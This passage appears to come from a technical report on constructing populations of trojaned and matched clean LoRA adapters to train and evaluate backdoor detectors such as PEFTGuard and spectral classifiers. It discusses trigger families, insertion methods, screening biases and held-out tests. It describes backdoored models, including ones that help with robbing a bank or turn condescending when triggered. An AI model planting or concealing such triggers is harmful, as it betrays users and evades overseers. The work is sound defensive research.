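The study didn't test its detector on trojans of a new kind, but Pitzalis and colleagues ran the first version, which used five statistics, on PADBench's adapters for sorting news. When they trained it on one kind of trigger and tested it on another, its average AUC was 0.48, no better than guessing. More surprisingly, it also did badly when they trained and tested it on the same kind, with an AUC of 0.45 for rare words, 0.41 for grammatical triggers and 0.64 for biblical style.

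The adapters differ from the study's own in several ways that could explain this. They have rank 256, far above the 8 to 32 that the study tried, and they change only two of the four attention matrices. They also change every layer, so layer 21 may carry only a small part of the trojan.

Pitzalis and colleagues blame the summary, which reduces a whole layer to five numbers. Their own detector, Z-PEFT, uses 16 spectral statistics to describe each attention head in every layer (a head is one of 32 blocks within the layer's attention matrices). It does this for the query update, the value update and their sum, which comes to about 49,000 numbers per adapter. A single logistic regression, trained on these numbers from 23 PADBench settings for Llama-2-7B, reached an AUC of 0.999 on new adapters from the same settings. Its accuracy was 98%, though Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using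 the number of trojaned adapters in the test set, which a defender wouldn't know.

The spectra of PADBench's adapters contain enough information to separate trojaned adapters from clean ones, and a detector can tell them apart without a billion inputs or a neural network. On one news-sorting task, extracting the features and fitting Z-PEFT took 31 minutes, whereas PEFTGuard had completed fewer than three passes through the same adapters after 24 hours.

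However, as with the other near-perfect scores, the detector may be reading some difference between the clean and trojaned adapters other than the trojan.

### Adapters on newer base models

PADBench's base models date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 studies of newer models have much smaller populations. The largest, in the revised spectral study, has 600 adapters for each of three base models.

*LoRAScan* (2026), which detects triggered prompts from spikes in an adapter's internal activity, uses 75 adapters, one for each combination of five base models, five ways of planting a trojan and three trojan behaviours (complying with harmful requests, writing negative text and refusing to answer). PADBench, by contrast, has few kinds of adapter but up to 250 of each. The LoRAScan set has no clean adapters, so it can't be used to train a meta-classifier. It would be useful for finding out which trojans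 an existing detector misses, because no two of its adapters have the same combination.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that 25 poisoned examples in a training set of about 600 were enough to trojan an adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The trojan worked on every triggered input, and the model with the adapter was 95% accurate on ordinary inputs. With training sets that small, a builder could feasibly train hundreds of adapters for a new base model.

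### What a shared base provides

The first benefit is that the weights line up across models. In most layers of a neural network, two units can swap places, together with all their connections, without changing what the network does. Two models trained from different random weights may therefore learn the same thing in different positions, which makes comparing them weight by weight meaningless. Fine-tunes of one base inherit its arrangement of units, and training rarely moves the weights far enough to disturb it. A given position in a given matrix thus means the same thing in all 9,300 of PADBench's Llama-2-7B adapters, and PEFTGuard relies on this when it learns from raw updates. Spectral statistics depend less on this alignment, because reordering a matrix's rows and columns doesn't change its singular values.

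The second benefit is a known clean reference, which makes subtraction possible and also lets a defender compare behaviour. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) examines the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates requests it refuses from those it answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, one clean adapter moved this direction moderately, while five adapters trojaned by different methods each moved it much further. With only one clean adapter for comparison, this is at most a hint, since other harmless fine-tuning might also move the direction a long way.

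The clean base can also help remove a trojan. Sun and colleagues tested several methods, including Fine-mixing, which blends a trojaned model's weights with those of the clean base and then trains briefly on clean data. On an adapter for film reviews, Fine-mixing cut the attack success rate from 100% to 7% and kept accuracy at 96%. Training on clean data alone cut the success rate to 10% and reduced accuracy to 94%.

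All of this assumes that the base is clean. If the base has a trojan, every model in the population inherits it, including those labelled clean, and a detector that sees only the adapters cannot find it.

Using one shared base removes the variation between base models, which is large. The revised spectral study compared 2,104 adapters on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by their average statistics, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two descriptions point the same way and negative when they point in opposing directions. Adapters on the same base averaged 0.32, and adapters on different bases averaged −0.15. The base model affected the statistics more than the presence of a trojan did, and the most informative statistic differed from one base to another.

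Removing this variation makes detection easier, but PEFTGuard needs a new classifier for any base whose matrices have different dimensions. This is less of a problem for adapters because an adapter doesn't work without its base, so Bob always knows which base a suspect adapter belongs to and which population he needs.

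## Choosing the trojans and the matching clean models

A shared base fixes the architecture and starting weights, but the builder still has to choose the trigger type, the trojan's behaviour, the insertion method, the dataset, the training strength, which weights can change and the random seed. If one of these is the same in every model, the detector is neither trained nor tested on variation in it, so its test score doesn't show how well it will do on a suspect model that differs. Builders face most of the same choices for the clean models but tend to give them less thought.

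### What goes wrong when a choice is fixed

If every trojan has the same type of trigger, the detector may learn only that type, as PEFTGuard often did. Using many triggers of one type doesn't help much. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, one of TrojAI's language contests had 197 trigger phrases, all of them words or short phrases inserted into the text. The same study found word triggers easier to detect than whole sentences or unusual sentence structures, so a population of word triggers probably also makes detectors look better than they are.

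When the trojan behaviour is fixed, a detector can look for the behaviour instead of the trojan, as it could with the fixed phrases in TrojAI's April 2024 round. If every trojaned model learns to write toxic text, as in much of PADBench, the detector may learn to recognise signs that a model was trained on toxic text. It may then flag a clean model that a moderation team fine-tuned on abusive messages.

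The insertion method affects where and how the weights change. Guo and colleagues distinguish corrupted-label attacks, in which the attacker sets the labels on the poisoned examples, from clean-label attacks, in which the attacker can't. Reese and colleagues describe techniques that skip most of the training and directly edit a stored association in a language model's middle layers. A detector trained only on fine-tuned models, where the changes usually span many layers, has no examples of such a concentrated edit.

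Small details of how a trojan is inserted can matter. In the April 2024 round, NIST placed the trojan's response either directly after the trigger or at a random later point in the training text. Reese and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 40 of these models to recognise inputs that set off a known trojan. Their average best AUC was 0.998 when the response came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it came later. The position of the response affected the score far more than the learning rate, the poisoning rate or the use of an adapter did. These classifiers recognise triggered inputs, not trojaned models, but a builder who did not vary the position could easily have missed the effect.

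If all the reference models are trained on one dataset, the detector may mistake the effect of a different dataset for a trojan, as it did with the fifth model in the toy case. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation* also found large differences in detection rates between its two datasets, which a single benchmark average would hide.

Training strength combines the share of poisoned data, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the length of training. Benchmarks usually draw these from a narrow range that works well. In TrojAI's language contest, the learning rate varied by a factor of four and the share of poisoned data from 1% to 10%. Detectors that did well at ordinary strength often failed on trojans planted at other strengths. The meta-classifier probably failed because the weights had changed in ways absent from its training set. The study suggests including models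 trained at several strengths.

Choosing which weights can change has a similar effect. PADBench's default adapter changes only the query and value matrices. A detector that reads only those matrices can't detect a trojan in the others.

Training every adapter from the same random seed can make detection look too easy. The seed determines the random numbers that an adapter's matrix A starts from. If A moves little during a short run, adapters with the same seed will change the base model along much the same directions. Bob's suspect adapter will have started from another seed, so it may not share those directions.

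A builder who can't vary everything could start with the triggers and the training strength. Reese and colleagues report that many TrojAI detectors worked well on new architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to learning rate, length of training, model accuracy and the characteristics of the trigger. Varying the datasets is still worth some effort, because they seem to affect false alarms.

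### Jumbo sampling

Xu and colleagues call their random drawing of trojans jumbo learning. One formula covers the broad family of triggers that they drew from:

x′ = (1 − m)x + m((1 − α)t + αx)

Here x is the original input, such as an image, and t is the trigger pattern. The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and α sets how transparent the trigger is. If a pixel has brightness 0.2 and the pattern has brightness 0.9 at that point, the pixel stays at 0.2 outside the mask. Inside it, an opaque trigger (α = 0) changes the pixel to 0.9, while a faint one (α = 0.9) changes it only to 0.27.

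The procedure draws m, t and α at random for each trojaned model. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole input in one case out of five and a small patch in the rest. The formula also works for electricity records and for sound, where the mask marks a stretch of time.

Training on trojaned models improved Xu and colleagues' detector. When they trained a version on clean models alone, it flagged any model that looked unusual. Its AUC was almost 1.00 on one test with electricity records, but no better than chance on film reviews. The jumbo version, which was also trained on trojaned models, did at least as well on all nine tests and much better on most.

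Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't describe every trojan, and they suggest widening the distribution when new kinds appear. They randomised only the trojaned half, and the clean models varied only in their starting weights.

### A random family for text

For film reviews, Xu and colleagues inserted a random phrase of one or two words at a random place. There was no faint version, because a word can't be partly inserted. The range of trojans was therefore much narrower than for images, which may partly explain why the score was lowest for film reviews.

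A broader family of text triggers could include any condition that an input may or may not meet. The table shows one way to divide this family. Its counts are rough guesses, except the count of two-token phrases, which is about a billion for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

| Trigger type | What the builder draws at random | Possible draws |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Tokens from the vocabulary | A billion or more |
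| Sentence structure | A grammatical template | Dozens |
| Style | A period, genre or level of formality | Hundreds |
| Topic | A subject from an encyclopaedia's index | Thousands |
| Situation | The date, the user's stated job or the stage of the conversation | Hundreds |
| Combination | Two of the above that must occur together | Very many |

If the builder drew from one long list of all these triggers, almost all the draws would be phrases or combinations containing them. The builder should first draw the trigger type, with an equal chance for each type, and then the details. Xu and colleagues similarly fixed the chance of a full-size trigger at one in five.

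Topics are a realistic type of trigger to include. Reese and colleagues describe work by Grimes and colleagues in which a concept such as "computer science" sets off the trojan, whatever words the user chooses. But the boundaries of a topic can be unclear. A question about statistics, for example, may or may not count as computer science. The training data therefore needs near misses, which are inputs that almost meet the condition but still get an ordinary answer. TrojAI did this with images by putting the trigger on the wrong kind of object and keeping the correct label, so that the network would learn the exact condition.

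Styles and topics can also vary in strength, the closest text equivalent of transparency. A text may be faintly archaic or mention computers only in passing. If the builder records this strength for each example, testers can check whether the trojan activates only on obvious cases.

### Matched clean controls

If the clean models are unmodified copies of the base model and the trojaned ones are fine-tunes of it, reference subtraction leaves only zeros for every clean model. A detector can then reach an AUC of 1.0 by recognising fine-tuning, since any nonzero number identifies a trojaned model. It would also flag every clean fine-tune that Bob downloads. Using strangers' fine-tunes as the clean models, such as those on Hugging Face, makes this shortcut less obvious but doesn't remove it.

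A matched clean control is a model made by the same recipe with only the trojan left out. The simplest way to get one is to build models in pairs. Both models in a pair use the same number of steps, learning rate, trainable weights, random seed and data, except that the clean one gets the original version of each poisoned example. The seed should differ between pairs. Both models in a pair should go together into either the detector's training set or its test set, because otherwise the detector will have trained on a near-copy of a test model.

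Trojaned and clean models can differ in ways that are easy to overlook, such as how long they train. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation* stops training its ordinary trojaned models once the attack success rate reaches 70%. A clean model has no such stopping point, so it should train for the same number of steps as its trojaned partner. The source of the training text can also differ, because language models often write the poisoned examples. If only the trojaned models train on machine-written text, the detector may learn to recognise machine-written text.

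### 1,080 kinds of trojaned model and 45 kinds of clean one

An example population has the six trigger types above and four behaviours: a fixed sentence, a wrong answer, a refusal and a condescending tone. The builder inserts trojans in three ways: fine-tuning on questions and answers, next-token training on running text, and preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. The builder also uses three training strengths and five datasets.

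| Choice | Options for trojaned models | Options for matched clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger type | 6 | – |
| Behaviour | 4 | – |
| Insertion method | 3 | 3 |
| Training strength | 3 | 3 |
| Dataset | 5 | 5 |
| Kinds of model | 1,080 | 45 |

A clean model has no trigger or behaviour to vary, so there are only 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 kinds of clean model. If the builder trains one model of each of the 1,080 trojaned kinds and the same number of clean models, the clean half will contain 24 near-copies of each kind and be less varied than the trojaned half.

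This matters most for false alarms, which can be measured only on clean models. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between models of the same recipe, the earlier correction makes the 1,080 clean models equivalent to about 86 independent ones, and adding more of the same 45 kinds can't raise that number above 90. If the detector raises no false alarms on them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4%. With 1,080 different kinds and no false alarms, the upper limit would be near 0.3%, though this is optimistic because models that share a dataset also resemble each other.

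Every dataset, method and strength should appear in both halves in similar proportions. If the builder added datasets only to the clean half, a detector could learn that any model trained on one of them is clean. The builder can instead give the clean half its own versions of the trigger and the behaviour.

| Kind of clean model | Calculation | Number of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain matched control | 3 × 3 × 5 | 45 |
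| Trigger present, ordinary answer | 6 × 45 | 270 |
| Behaviour present at random, no trigger | 4 × 45 | 180 |
| Harmless behaviour that depends on a trigger | 6 × 4 × 45 | 1,080 |
| Total | | 1,575 |

To stop the detector from relying on the trigger text or the behaviour alone, the controls should include some models that contain the trigger but give ordinary answers and others that show the behaviour at random. Some of the second kind will be models that occasionally answer wrongly, which detectors can mistake for trojaned ones.

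Harmless conditional behaviours add the most variety to the clean models. A model might switch to metric units when the user mentions a European city, or use simpler words when the user says they are a child. Such behaviours are common in legitimate fine-tunes, and most chat models have at least one, because they refuse dangerous requests.

It is debatable whether models with a harmless "if this, then that" rule should be labelled clean or trojaned, because the rule may look just like a trojan in the weights. If the builder calls these models clean, the detector has to learn what makes a behaviour harmful, which may not be possible from the weights. If he calls them trojaned, the detector will flag many ordinary products. It seems best to put them in a third group, report the detector's score on it separately, and let Bob decide how much those alarms bother him. A harmless rule that depends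 on a secret, meaningless string belongs with the trojans for most purposes, because legitimate developers rarely have a reason to include one.

The design costs less than 1,080 separate recipes would. The builder has to create only 18 parts, made up of six trigger types, four behaviours, three methods and five datasets, because the strengths are just settings. If each part takes a day's work at $800, as assumed earlier, the parts cost $14,400, and four harmless behaviours add $3,200. Training and judging 2,160 adapters at $6 each adds about $13,000.

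A builder with money for only 200 models can make 100 random draws from the 1,080 kinds of trojaned model and build a plain matched control for each. The trojaned models will cover about 96 kinds, with roughly 17 models for each trigger type, and the controls will cover about 40 of the 45 clean kinds. Replacing half of the plain controls with other kinds of clean model would make the clean models more varied with almost no extra computation, but the replacements would no longer exactly match their trojaned models.

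### Screening

Builders usually discard the models that fail their tests. For the April 2024 round, TrojAI accepted a trojaned model only if it scored above 0.38 on MMLU, where guessing scores 0.25, and each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. NIST trained 209 models for a round that used 24. For the question-answering round of August 2023, a trojaned model had to score above 0.75 on a standard accuracy measure both with and without the trigger.

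Screening on attack success leaves a population of strong trojans, but a weak trojan can still be useful to an attacker. If a trojan works only 10% of the time and users trigger it 1,000 times, the model will misbehave about 100 times. Reese and colleagues tested how much the screening had inflated the measured performance of TrojAI's detectors by running them on models that had failed only the attack-success test.

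In the question-answering round, the median detector lost less than 0.05 of AUC on the weak trojans. For the April 2024 round, Reese and colleagues took four entries with perfect scores on the official test set and ran them on 12 models with weaker trojans. But here the entries' performance varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. A likely reason is that the best-known detectors in that round looked for memorised text, which a half-learned trojan produces less readily. Twelve models are too few for precise figures, but the perfect scores clearly depended in part on the screening.

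Screening can also give the detector an unintended clue. Suppose the builder trains 360 trojaned models at each of three strengths, and 40% pass at the lowest strength, 80% at the middle one and 95% at the highest. That leaves 144, 288 and 342 models, so 44% of the trojaned models are from the highest strength and 19% from the lowest. The clean models aren't screened, because they have no trojan to test, so a third of them are from each strength. A detector that measured only training strength would reach an AUC of 0.59 without learning anything about trojans.

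If the builder discards the clean partner of every rejected trojaned model, the two halves keep the same mix of strengths. The population still lacks weak trojans, so the builder should keep these in a separate test group with their measured success rates. The builder can then report detection scores separately for weak, medium and strong trojans.

A test of general ability causes a similar problem in the clean half, because it removes the mediocre models, which are also the most likely to cause false alarms. If Bob downloads models that nobody has screened, he should expect a higher false-alarm rate than the one measured on the population. Here too, the builder could keep some of the mediocre models for a separate test.

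### Clean models that look trojaned

Ordinary misclassification caused many of TrojAI's false alarms, and teams had to build filters to remove these false trojans.

Several teams misclassified some of the same clean models. Reese and colleagues took each team's best entry for the first 12 rounds and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams got wrong. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three. This weakens the case for using one detector to check another's alarms.

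Reese and colleagues looked for what the commonly misjudged clean models had in common by comparing their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models from the same round. In round 5, where the models judged the sentiment of reviews, detectors commonly misjudged 36 of the 252 clean models. Half of the 36 were trained on a single dataset of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 datasets. The comparison can't show whether the grocery data gave the models trojan-like weaknesses or was so unusual that the detectors couldn't handle it.

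In several rounds, the misjudged clean models had also received more adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist adversarial examples. The organisers had used this training deliberately to make their networks robust. The pattern didn't hold in every round, and many networks with strong adversarial training were judged correctly, so it is only a correlation. A builder should still vary the amount of adversarial training in both the trojaned and the clean models.

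Reese and colleagues also discuss "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a misleading pattern from data that nobody has tampered with. A classifier trained on images where cows mostly stand on grass may rely on the grass to identify them, and anyone who noticed could use grass as a trigger. A language model might give biased answers to a particular kind of phrasing because its training text contained similar answers.

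Their experiments on language models, however, used only planted trojans. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to earlier words while processing later ones. In one test, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trojaned through preference training, agreed to help with robbing a bank only when the trigger was present. The trigger received a large share of the attention, but the measurement added up the attention to the trigger word's seven tokens, so a long word would have scored high in any case.

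A second, fairer test compared three versions of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One was clean, and the other two were trained to answer condescendingly when the prompt contained a trigger word, "thick" for one and "seriously" for the other. On five prompts for each word, attention to the word was higher in the model trained on it than in the other two. Each trojaned model thus served as an extra control for the other's trigger.

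The experiments don't show how common natural trojans are in language models, or whether attention could distinguish them from planted ones. A model that had picked up a misleading pattern by itself might also attend more to the words involved. Reese and colleagues leave that work for later, so there is no published TrojAI figure for how many "clean" language models have natural trojans. When a detector flags a clean control, the builder should look for an input that makes the model misbehave before counting the alarm as a false positive.

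## Testing whether a detector has learned only how its population was built

PEFTGuard, the spectral detectors and the linear weight classifier all score close to perfectly when their test models come from the same build recipes as their training models. They may have learned what a trojan does to a model's weights, or only the traces those few recipes leave, in which case they will fail on models built differently. A test set built from the same recipes can't separate these explanations, because either kind of detector would do well on it.

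### Leaving out one part of the recipe

A held-out recipe test uses models whose recipe was absent from the detector's training set. A builder with a varied population can run many of these tests without making a single new model:

1. Choose one option from the recipe, such as one trigger type or one dataset.
2. Remove all the trojaned models with that option from the training set, together with their matched clean controls.
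3. Train the detector from the beginning on what remains, including any selection of weights or layers, and fix its threshold.
4. Test it on the removed models.
5. Put them back and repeat with the next option.

The example population with 1,080 kinds of trojaned model has 21 options in all, so it needs 21 tests. These take almost no compute with a logistic regression on a short description of each model. With PEFTGuard they could take weeks, since Pitzalis and colleagues needed more than eight hours for each pass through a single set of adapters.

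Removing models also shrinks the training set, and the score may fall for that reason alone. For example, leaving out one of three insertion methods removes a third of the population. The builder should therefore train a comparison detector on the population with the same number of models removed at random. Only the gap between the two detectors' scores reflects the unfamiliar recipe.

Leaving out a dataset, an insertion method or a strength changes both the trojaned and clean halves of the population, so the test measures false alarms as well as missed trojans. Leaving out a trigger type or a behaviour changes only the trojaned half, because a plain control has neither, so the test can't measure how often the detector would flag an unfamiliar clean model.

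In a population of 100 trojaned models and 100 controls, each trigger type has about 17 trojaned models, so a detector that catches all 17 could still have a true detection rate as low as 80% for that type. The builder should publish the worst of the 21 results as well as the average, because an attacker can pick the recipe. A detector with an AUC of 0.99 on 20 options and 0.50 on the other averages 0.97. Bob's suspect model will probably differ from the population in several ways at once, so a few tests should leave out combinations, such as one dataset together with one trigger type.

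### PEFTGuard on unfamiliar triggers

Sun and colleagues ran this kind of test on their adapters for sorting news stories. They trained one version of PEFTGuard on each of the four trigger types and tested every version on all four. Each cell gives the accuracy and then the AUC, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on rare words | Tested on a fixed sentence | Tested on a grammatical template | Tested on biblical style |
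|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100%, 1.000 | 50%, 0.670 | 50%, 0.722 | 50%, 0.662 |
| Fixed sentence | 54%, 0.851 | 98%, 0.996 | 54%, 0.892 | 64%, 0.965 |
| Grammatical template | 57%, 0.828 | 61%, 0.845 | 99%, 0.998 | 95%, 0.986 |
| Biblical style | 50%, 0.795 | 50%, 0.718 | 50%, 0.849 | 100%, 1.000 |

In eleven of the twelve cases where the trigger type changed, accuracy was between 50% and 64%. The exception was the version trained on grammatical templates, which reached 95% on biblical style. Detectors did not consistently transfer between similar triggers. Grammatical templates and biblical style both rewrite the whole text, but the version trained on biblical style got only 50% on grammatical templates. The fixed-sentence version also ranked biblical-style trojans much better than rare-word ones, although rare words and fixed sentences are both insertions.

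All four sets of trojaned adapters share the same 250 clean ones, so changing the trigger left the clean half essentially unchanged. The detector versions trained on rare-word and biblical-style triggers made no errors on their own test sets, which means they classified the clean adapters correctly. Their 50% accuracy on other triggers must then come from classifying every trojaned adapter as clean.

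### What an accuracy of 50% can mean

Yet in those same cases the AUC was between 0.66 and 0.85, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The two measures can disagree because only accuracy depends on the threshold. Here are three invented detectors, each tested on four clean and four trojaned models with a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Scores of clean models | Scores of trojaned models | Accuracy | AUC |
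|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.01, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.06, 0.07 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Shifted threshold | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.04, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 50% | 0.94 |
| Reversed ranking | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 50% | 0.00 |

All three detectors classify every model as clean. The one with the shifted threshold is still useful, because lowering its threshold to 0.07 would catch three of the four trojans without a false alarm. PEFTGuard shows this pattern to varying degrees on unfamiliar triggers. It still tends to score trojaned adapters higher than clean ones, but the scores no longer reach the threshold.

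How much a better threshold would help depends on the AUC. If clean and trojaned scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible threshold gives about 90% accuracy at an AUC of 0.965, 77% at 0.849 and 62% at 0.662. Bob can't find that threshold without labelled trojans of the new type, but he can set one from clean adapters alone, for example the score that 5% of them exceed, provided the detector did not train on those adapters. Under the same assumption, this threshold would catch about 82% of the new trojans at an AUC of 0.965 but only 15% at 0.662.

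This works only if the suspect's recipe leaves the scores of clean models where they were. The rank of an adapter can move them. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a simple statistic of the update's size separated clean from trojaned adapters perfectly at ranks 8, 16 and 32. But the threshold from rank 16 missed every trojaned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Rank at least appears in the configuration file that comes with an adapter, so a defender can keep a separate threshold for each rank. The length of training, which also affects the size of an update, usually has to be taken on trust. (The perfect separation at ranks 8 and 32 is weak evidence too. Each had only six adapters, and if three of them were clean, a meaningless number would rank them perfectly one time in 20.)

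PEFTGuard generalized better across ranks. After training on adapters of rank 256, it correctly classified between 96% and 100% of adapters at eight other ranks from 8 to 2,048. It also generalized to most other kinds of adapter. A version trained on plain LoRA scored 100% on QLoRA and at least 99% on LoRA+ and DoRA.

### A reversed ranking

On AdaLoRA adapters, that same version had an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.000. In all three training runs, every trojaned adapter scored below every clean one. A detector that had learned nothing relevant would have an AUC of about 0.5, so PEFTGuard was detecting a consistent difference between the two groups but scoring them in the wrong order.

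Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA may produce a different pattern of trojan because it adjusts the rank during training. Low rank alone doesn't explain the result, since the LoRA+ adapters also have rank 8 and PEFTGuard handled them well. It may matter that the trojans in the AdaLoRA adapters rarely worked. Perhaps the detector relies on some side effect of poisoned training whose sign reverses when the trojan mostly fails to take hold. Sun and colleagues did not investigate this.

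The AdaLoRA adapters have the same base model, dataset, trigger and behaviour as the LoRA adapters. Changing only how the update is parameterised reversed the detector's classification, so it seems unlikely that the detector had learned to recognise trojans themselves.

A builder who gets an AUC near zero should first check for swapped labels. If the labels are right, inverting the scores doesn't justify claiming a perfect detector, because the builder knows to invert them only from these adapters' labels, and Bob's suspect has no label.

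### Training on three trigger types

Results improved when Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on three trigger types and tested it on the fourth, but they introduced contrastive training and model averaging at the same time. Contrastive training adds a term to the training objective that pulls the classifier's internal representations of same-label adapters together and pushes those of different labels apart, so trojaned adapters with different triggers end up near one another. Model averaging means training several copies of the classifier on the same data and averaging their parameters.

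| Trigger type left out | Accuracy on it | AUC on it | Accuracy on the three familiar types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical style | 95% | 0.989 | 95% |
| Fixed sentence | 93% | 0.922 | 93% |
| Grammatical template | 91% | 0.993 | 100% |
| Rare words | 90% | 0.946 | 94% |

In three of the four cases, accuracy on familiar triggers was lower than that of the versions trained on one type, which had scored at least 98% on that type. For a defender who doesn't know which triggers to expect, that loss is worth accepting.

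Sun and colleagues took the method apart for one of these cases, in which the grammatical template was the unfamiliar trigger.

| Trigger types in training | Contrastive training | Copies averaged | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, words | Yes | 3 | 50% | 0.815 |
| Words, style | Yes | 3 | 57% | 0.971 |
| Sentence, style | Yes | 3 | 59% | 0.973 |
| Sentence, words, style | Yes | None | 68% | 0.972 |
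| Sentence, words, style | No | 3 | 74% | 0.936 |
| Sentence, words, style | Yes | 2 | 85% | 0.988 |
| Sentence, words, style | Yes | 3 | 91% | 0.993 |

With two trigger types, the AUC was already 0.97 if one of them was biblical style. With three copies averaged in each case, adding the third type raised the AUC by only 0.02, while accuracy rose from under 60% to 91%. Most of the improvement therefore came from more scores falling on the correct side of the threshold, not from better ranking. A builder who can set the threshold from clean adapters may get much of the same benefit without adding a third type.

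These variants were compared on the left-out trigger type. Picking the best variant this way uses that type for tuning, so a fair test then requires another unfamiliar type, but PADBench has no fifth type for news stories.

The four successes are also weaker evidence than the number of adapters suggests, because each trigger type counts as only one trial. By the earlier calculation for perfect scores, four successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 40% on new types. The four tests also held almost everything else constant. All the trojaned adapters learned to answer "World", so PEFTGuard may have learned to detect the effect of forcing that answer.

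### When more than the trigger changes

The clearest published failure of weight analysis under changed conditions came in round 13 of TrojAI, where the test models differed from the training models in more than their triggers. Huster and colleagues' linear classifier scored an AUC of 0.52 there, against 0.93 for the best competing method.

None of the seven variants of the linear classifier scored above 0.56, so the choice of preprocessing wasn't the problem. The standard variant also made confident errors. Its cross-entropy was 1.14, which is worse than the 0.69 a detector would have scored by giving every model a 50% probability of being trojaned.

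Huster and colleagues got much better results in their experiment with 400 small image classifiers, where only the trigger differed between the training and test sets. One trigger was a checkerboard patch, which changes the image little in total, and the other was a faint watermark, which changes no single pixel by much. They split the clean models between the two triggers, so no clean model was in both sets.

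| Network | Trained on | Tested on | AUC, sorted weights | AUC, unsorted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.99 | 0.47 |

The unsorted results give little information about triggers, because these networks started from random weights and the unsorted method did badly on them even when the trigger stayed the same. With sorting, the detector transferred well. It transferred better in one direction than the other for the fully connected network, as PEFTGuard did between grammar and style, so a builder with two options should test transfer in both directions.

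Training strength can cause failures as complete as the one in round 13. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* describes a meta-classifier trained on 80 models and validated on 20 more, with settings from the range that TrojAI used. On a hate speech dataset, it caught 100% of trojaned models trained at ordinary strength and 0% at another strength. Across two datasets, three triggers and three detectors, stronger and weaker training each made trojans harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. These figures cover only trojaned models, so the effect on false alarms is unknown. If the training population had covered several strengths, leaving out one at a time would probably have exposed the weakness. These tests don't measure deliberate evasion, in which an attacker tunes a model against the detector.

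Detectors that query a model can also depend on the recipe through their choice of queries. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests a detector that adds many phrases to the start of a prompt and measures how the adapter's answers change. Its AUC was 1.000 when some of the phrases shared words with the trigger and about 0.92 when none did. In the second case, it caught 83% to 87% of the trojans with no false alarms. With a longer trigger made of common English words, one of the detector's two statistics failed entirely. A held-out test for such a detector should leave out queries that resemble the trigger.

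### Whether the features also predict the dataset

The held-out tests can use only recipes that the builder has. As another check on the same population, the builder trains a second classifier on the detector's features to predict something unrelated to trojans, such as the dataset, the random seed or the week each model was made.

A classifier trained to predict an irrelevant fact about how a model was built, such as its fine-tuning dataset, will often succeed, because a model's weights reflect the text it was trained on. This becomes a problem when the fact is more common among the trojaned models than the clean ones, or the reverse. Suppose 80% of the trojaned models and 20% of the clean ones were fine-tuned on the same news dataset. A detector that recognised only that dataset would have an AUC of 0.80. Calculating the AUC separately for each dataset would reveal this, because the AUC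 would fall to 0.5 within each one. The builder can do the same for every insertion method and training strength at no cost.

A run with shuffled labels tests whether information about the test models is leaking into training. The builder assigns the labels "clean" and "trojaned" at random and repeats the entire procedure, including the selection of weights. The AUC should be near 0.5, and if it stays well above that, there is a leak. With 25 models of each label in the test set, a single run can give an AUC between about 0.34 and 0.66 by chance, so the builder should average several runs.

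The random seed is worth checking separately. For one of the larger models in the *Token-Level* study, the seed affected the weight statistics more than the number of poisoned examples did. If trojaned and clean models come from different sets of seeds, a detector could separate them by the seeds' effects on the weights.

### Replacing the clean controls

Detectors train on clean models as well as trojaned ones, but few published tests change the clean models. To run such a test, the builder keeps the trained detector and the trojaned test models and replaces the clean test models with ones from another source. If the AUC falls sharply, the detector had learned what the original clean models had in common.

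Adapters from a public site are the easiest replacements to obtain. They only need to be made for the right base model and change the same matrices as those in the reference population. They have no labels, but if one in a thousand is trojaned, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no trojans, so nearly every alarm will be false. If the detector flags 30 of the 100, its false-alarm rate on real downloads is about 30%, whatever it was on the matched controls. If the population includes models with harmless conditional behaviours, those can serve as a harder set of replacements.

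PEFTGuard's tests on other ranks and other kinds of adapter did use new clean adapters and produced few false alarms, but all of those adapters came from the same instruction-following dataset. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the spectral study, drew test adapters from a wider range of tasks: instruction-following, reasoning, question answering, code and classification. Its detectors raised no false alarms on the 150 clean test adapters for the three base models, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. This is the best evidence that a weight-based detector can avoid false alarms on varied clean models, though the study tested new adapters for familiar tasks, which is easier than testing adapters for unfamiliar ones.

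### How far purpose-built models resemble real ones

Even a detector that passes all these tests has been trained and tested only on models that researchers made for the purpose. Two studies examine whether such models are unusual in ways that make them easy to detect. Both involve deliberately trained hidden properties, though neither concerns a reference population for trojans.

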